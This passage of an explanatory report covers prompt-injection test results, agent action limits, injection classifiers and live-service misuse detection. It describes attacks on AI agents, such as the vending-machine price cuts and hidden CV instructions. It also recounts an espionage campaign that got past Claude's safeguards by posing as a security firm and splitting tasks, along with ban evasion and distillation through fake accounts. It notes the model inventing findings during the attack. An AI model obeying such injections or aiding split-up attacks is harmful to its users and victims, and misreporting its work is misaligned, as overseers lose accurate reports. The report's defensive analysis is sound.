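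The evidence for comparing companies is much weaker. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent task with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on connected services such as email, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Two tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different results. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks on it that people had written for the 2025 competition and found no real successes. On Gray Swan's newer set, Anthropic measured a 20.0% chance of success within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be correct because the attack sets differ. The newer set consists of 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, and it has different scenarios, including some in which the agent operates a screen. It is also a static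 test, so even Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by studying Opus 5.

### Limiting what an agent may do

An alternative to training is to assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. An assistant that can read email but has no way to send data can't forward a private message, however persuasive the injection is. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so it also holds against future attacks. CaMeL, a 2025 design, follows this principle by treating the language model as an untrusted component.

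The case for limits is partly that training may never be enough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An operator could often separate these two abilities, for example by denying an agent that browses unfamiliar websites access to the user's mail.

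A poorly chosen limit may give little protection. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. It also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. A minimum price based on what each item cost would have prevented the first two losses, whatever the attacker wrote.

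Restricting an agent's tools also makes it less useful. For example, an assistant that isn't allowed to send email can't reply to it. Some attacks also need no forbidden action. A model that screens job applications has to be able to approve them, so restricting its tools won't stop a hidden instruction in a CV from getting the application approved. Nor will it stop a hidden instruction in a document from making the model summarise the document falsely. In these cases the model itself has to recognise that the instruction didn't come from its user, which adversarial training tries to teach it to do.

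The Gemini team and Chen and colleagues, who developed Meta-SecAlign, therefore want to combine training with restrictions on actions. The Gemini team calls adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, and Chen and colleagues describe such restrictions as complementary to their method.

Anthropic's browsing tests provide some evidence for adding protection outside the model. The company's "auto mode" combines activation probes, which check incoming text for injections, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 test environments against Opus 4.8, 71 against Mythos 5 and 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode, they succeeded in one environment against Opus 4.8 and in none against the other two models.

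Auto mode made the weaker models almost as safe as the strongest in this test, which favours outside controls over training. The classifier probably accounted for much of the improvement, because in computer use the probes alone reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Anthropic likewise found that better safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 in browsing from 8.0% to 1.4%, while an older set reduced it only to 7.6%.

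A classifier can make mistakes, so auto mode is a less certain protection than removing a tool altogether. Zero successful attacks in 129 environments is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar environments. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't explain how far the attackers could adjust to auto mode. It also doesn't report with these results how often auto mode blocks an action that the user wanted.

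## Misuse detected on live services

Filters mostly judge one exchange or one action at a time, and the published tests count attacks that researchers staged. On a live service, a provider can also review everything an account has done over days or weeks. Anthropic's reports from 2025 and 2026 show that it has caught spies, fraudsters and competitors this way, but often only after they had broken into several organisations or collected millions of answers. One operator returned within days of a ban.

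### From single requests to accounts

Some misuse looks harmless in each exchange. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

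Account-level detection draws on information that a filter for single requests ignores, such as payment details, network addresses, the timing of requests and how closely requests from different accounts resemble one another. Each signal is weak by itself, but several together can be strong. If they are independent, they combine like this:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Each ratio is a signal's frequency among fraudulent accounts divided by its frequency among honest ones. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudulent network. If an account shares a payment card with strangers, and this is 100 times as common in such networks, the probability rises to about 1%. If its requests also arrive in step with those of other accounts (a ratio of 50), the probability rises to 33%, and near-identical prompts (a ratio of 20) raise it to 91%. The formula assumes that the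 signals are independent, but real signals rarely are. Employees of one company may share a card, work the same hours and use the same template, so the formula can give an honest customer a high probability of fraud.

This is one reason to have people investigate before the provider acts. Anthropic's investigators try to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so they can act against the whole group. They can ban the accounts, warn the victims and pass information to other companies or the authorities. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

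*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's 0-to-100 risk score for hackers, which helps investigators decide which cases matter most. It adds points for the threat the person poses, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the points gives that person a score above zero, but the score no longer indicates whether an attack is likely to succeed.

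### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

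The attackers posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

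The model's training and the safeguards of the time did not stop the campaign at first. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so the pattern over many requests revealed the group. Even a summary of the account's hacking techniques might not have revealed it. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, fewer than several low-risk users. The group stood out because its software had Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

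Ten days is quick for an investigation, but the attacks moved faster. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six to copy and sort a database. Banning attackers from Claude also doesn't end their access to a victim's systems. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed this access to other teams for longer-term use, and those teams might not need Claude. Victims therefore had to know about the break-in to shut the intruders out.

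The public account leaves out much that an outsider would need to check it. Anthropic gives no start date, so readers can't calculate how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. It also doesn't publish the number of accounts, the victims' names or technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could use to search their own records. It did share information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations.

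Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for basic facts about the campaign. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second. To its credit, it corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody outside the company had the logs needed to catch the error.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more informative in this respect because it includes technical indicators for several cases. One case is a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. Microsoft had already described one of the operation's methods, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi networks, in July. This provides some outside support for Anthropic's account.

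The same report describes criminals who worked even faster than the 2025 spies, in one case going from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For roughly three weeks, they also used an AI service key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes misuse harder to detect because the account has a genuine customer's payment details and history.

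### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Account-level detection is even more important against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and a single distillation request can be harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

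Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. DeepSeek's alleged accounts stood out because they shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic traced some of them to specific researchers through technical data sent with their requests.

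By September, Anthropic had added campaigns by other companies and much larger counts:

| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
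| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | – |

The figures show that detecting a campaign is much easier than stopping it. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The later total for May to July is at least 122 million higher, so the additional exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missed in the first count. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

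Resellers make such moves easy. They run large networks of fake accounts, replace those that get banned and mix copying requests with those of ordinary customers. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

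DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a related US accusation, that Moonshot had copied American models to build its Kimi K3. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, describes distillation as widespread in both countries. That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fake accounts, which are central to Anthropic's complaint.

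Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it hasn't published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. This makes Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek more credible, but it doesn't confirm any of Anthropic's counts.

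### What the counts leave out

Threat reports can show that monitoring sometimes works, and occasionally how long detection took, but not the provider's recall, which is the share of all misuse that it caught, because undetected misuse isn't counted. If a provider banned 1,000 abusive accounts, its report would look the same whether it had missed 100 others (91% recall) or 9,000 (10% recall).

A rise in detected misuse can reflect more misuse or better detection. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample includes only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques used, so it may not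 be typical even of the misuse Anthropic caught.

Providers could try to estimate how much they miss by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse:

estimated total = found by method A × found by method B / found by both

If automated tools find 100 abusive accounts, investigators following outside tips find 60, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 (100 × 60 ÷ 30). The two methods together found 130, so about 70 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same accounts, for example those whose text the provider doesn't keep. Guru and colleagues write that automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts between them, but don't report how many each found or how many both found.

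In May 2026, Anthropic ran into the problem of missing text. One of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The block led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content.

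Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. Anthropic concludes that safe access in this field requires checks on accounts and institutions, along with some data retention.

A lack of detected misuse is also hard to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of the reported misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models have stricter filters, so this could mean that the filters work, that attackers went elsewhere or that monitoring missed the misuse. Anthropic observed attackers going elsewhere in one case. Zhipu employees abandoned an attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities and continued the copying on an older Claude model and a rival company's model because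 they considered the safeguards weaker.

### The hold on new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether people can use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also discloses that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

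In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

A filter can be good enough for one model but not for a stronger one. If it lets through one attack in 1,000 on both, each success on the stronger model gives the attacker more help. So the hold doesn't mean that Anthropic considers its filters useless, or that it has lost confidence in them for models already on sale.

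Still, the decision is a more reliable sign of how confident the company is than a favourable test result, because holding back a finished model costs money. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an overly broad biology filter to avoid such a delay, but by November it preferred to delay some launches. Amodei's quoted explanation gives no recall, false-positive rate or other figure that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell or check whether they are good enough when the releases resume.
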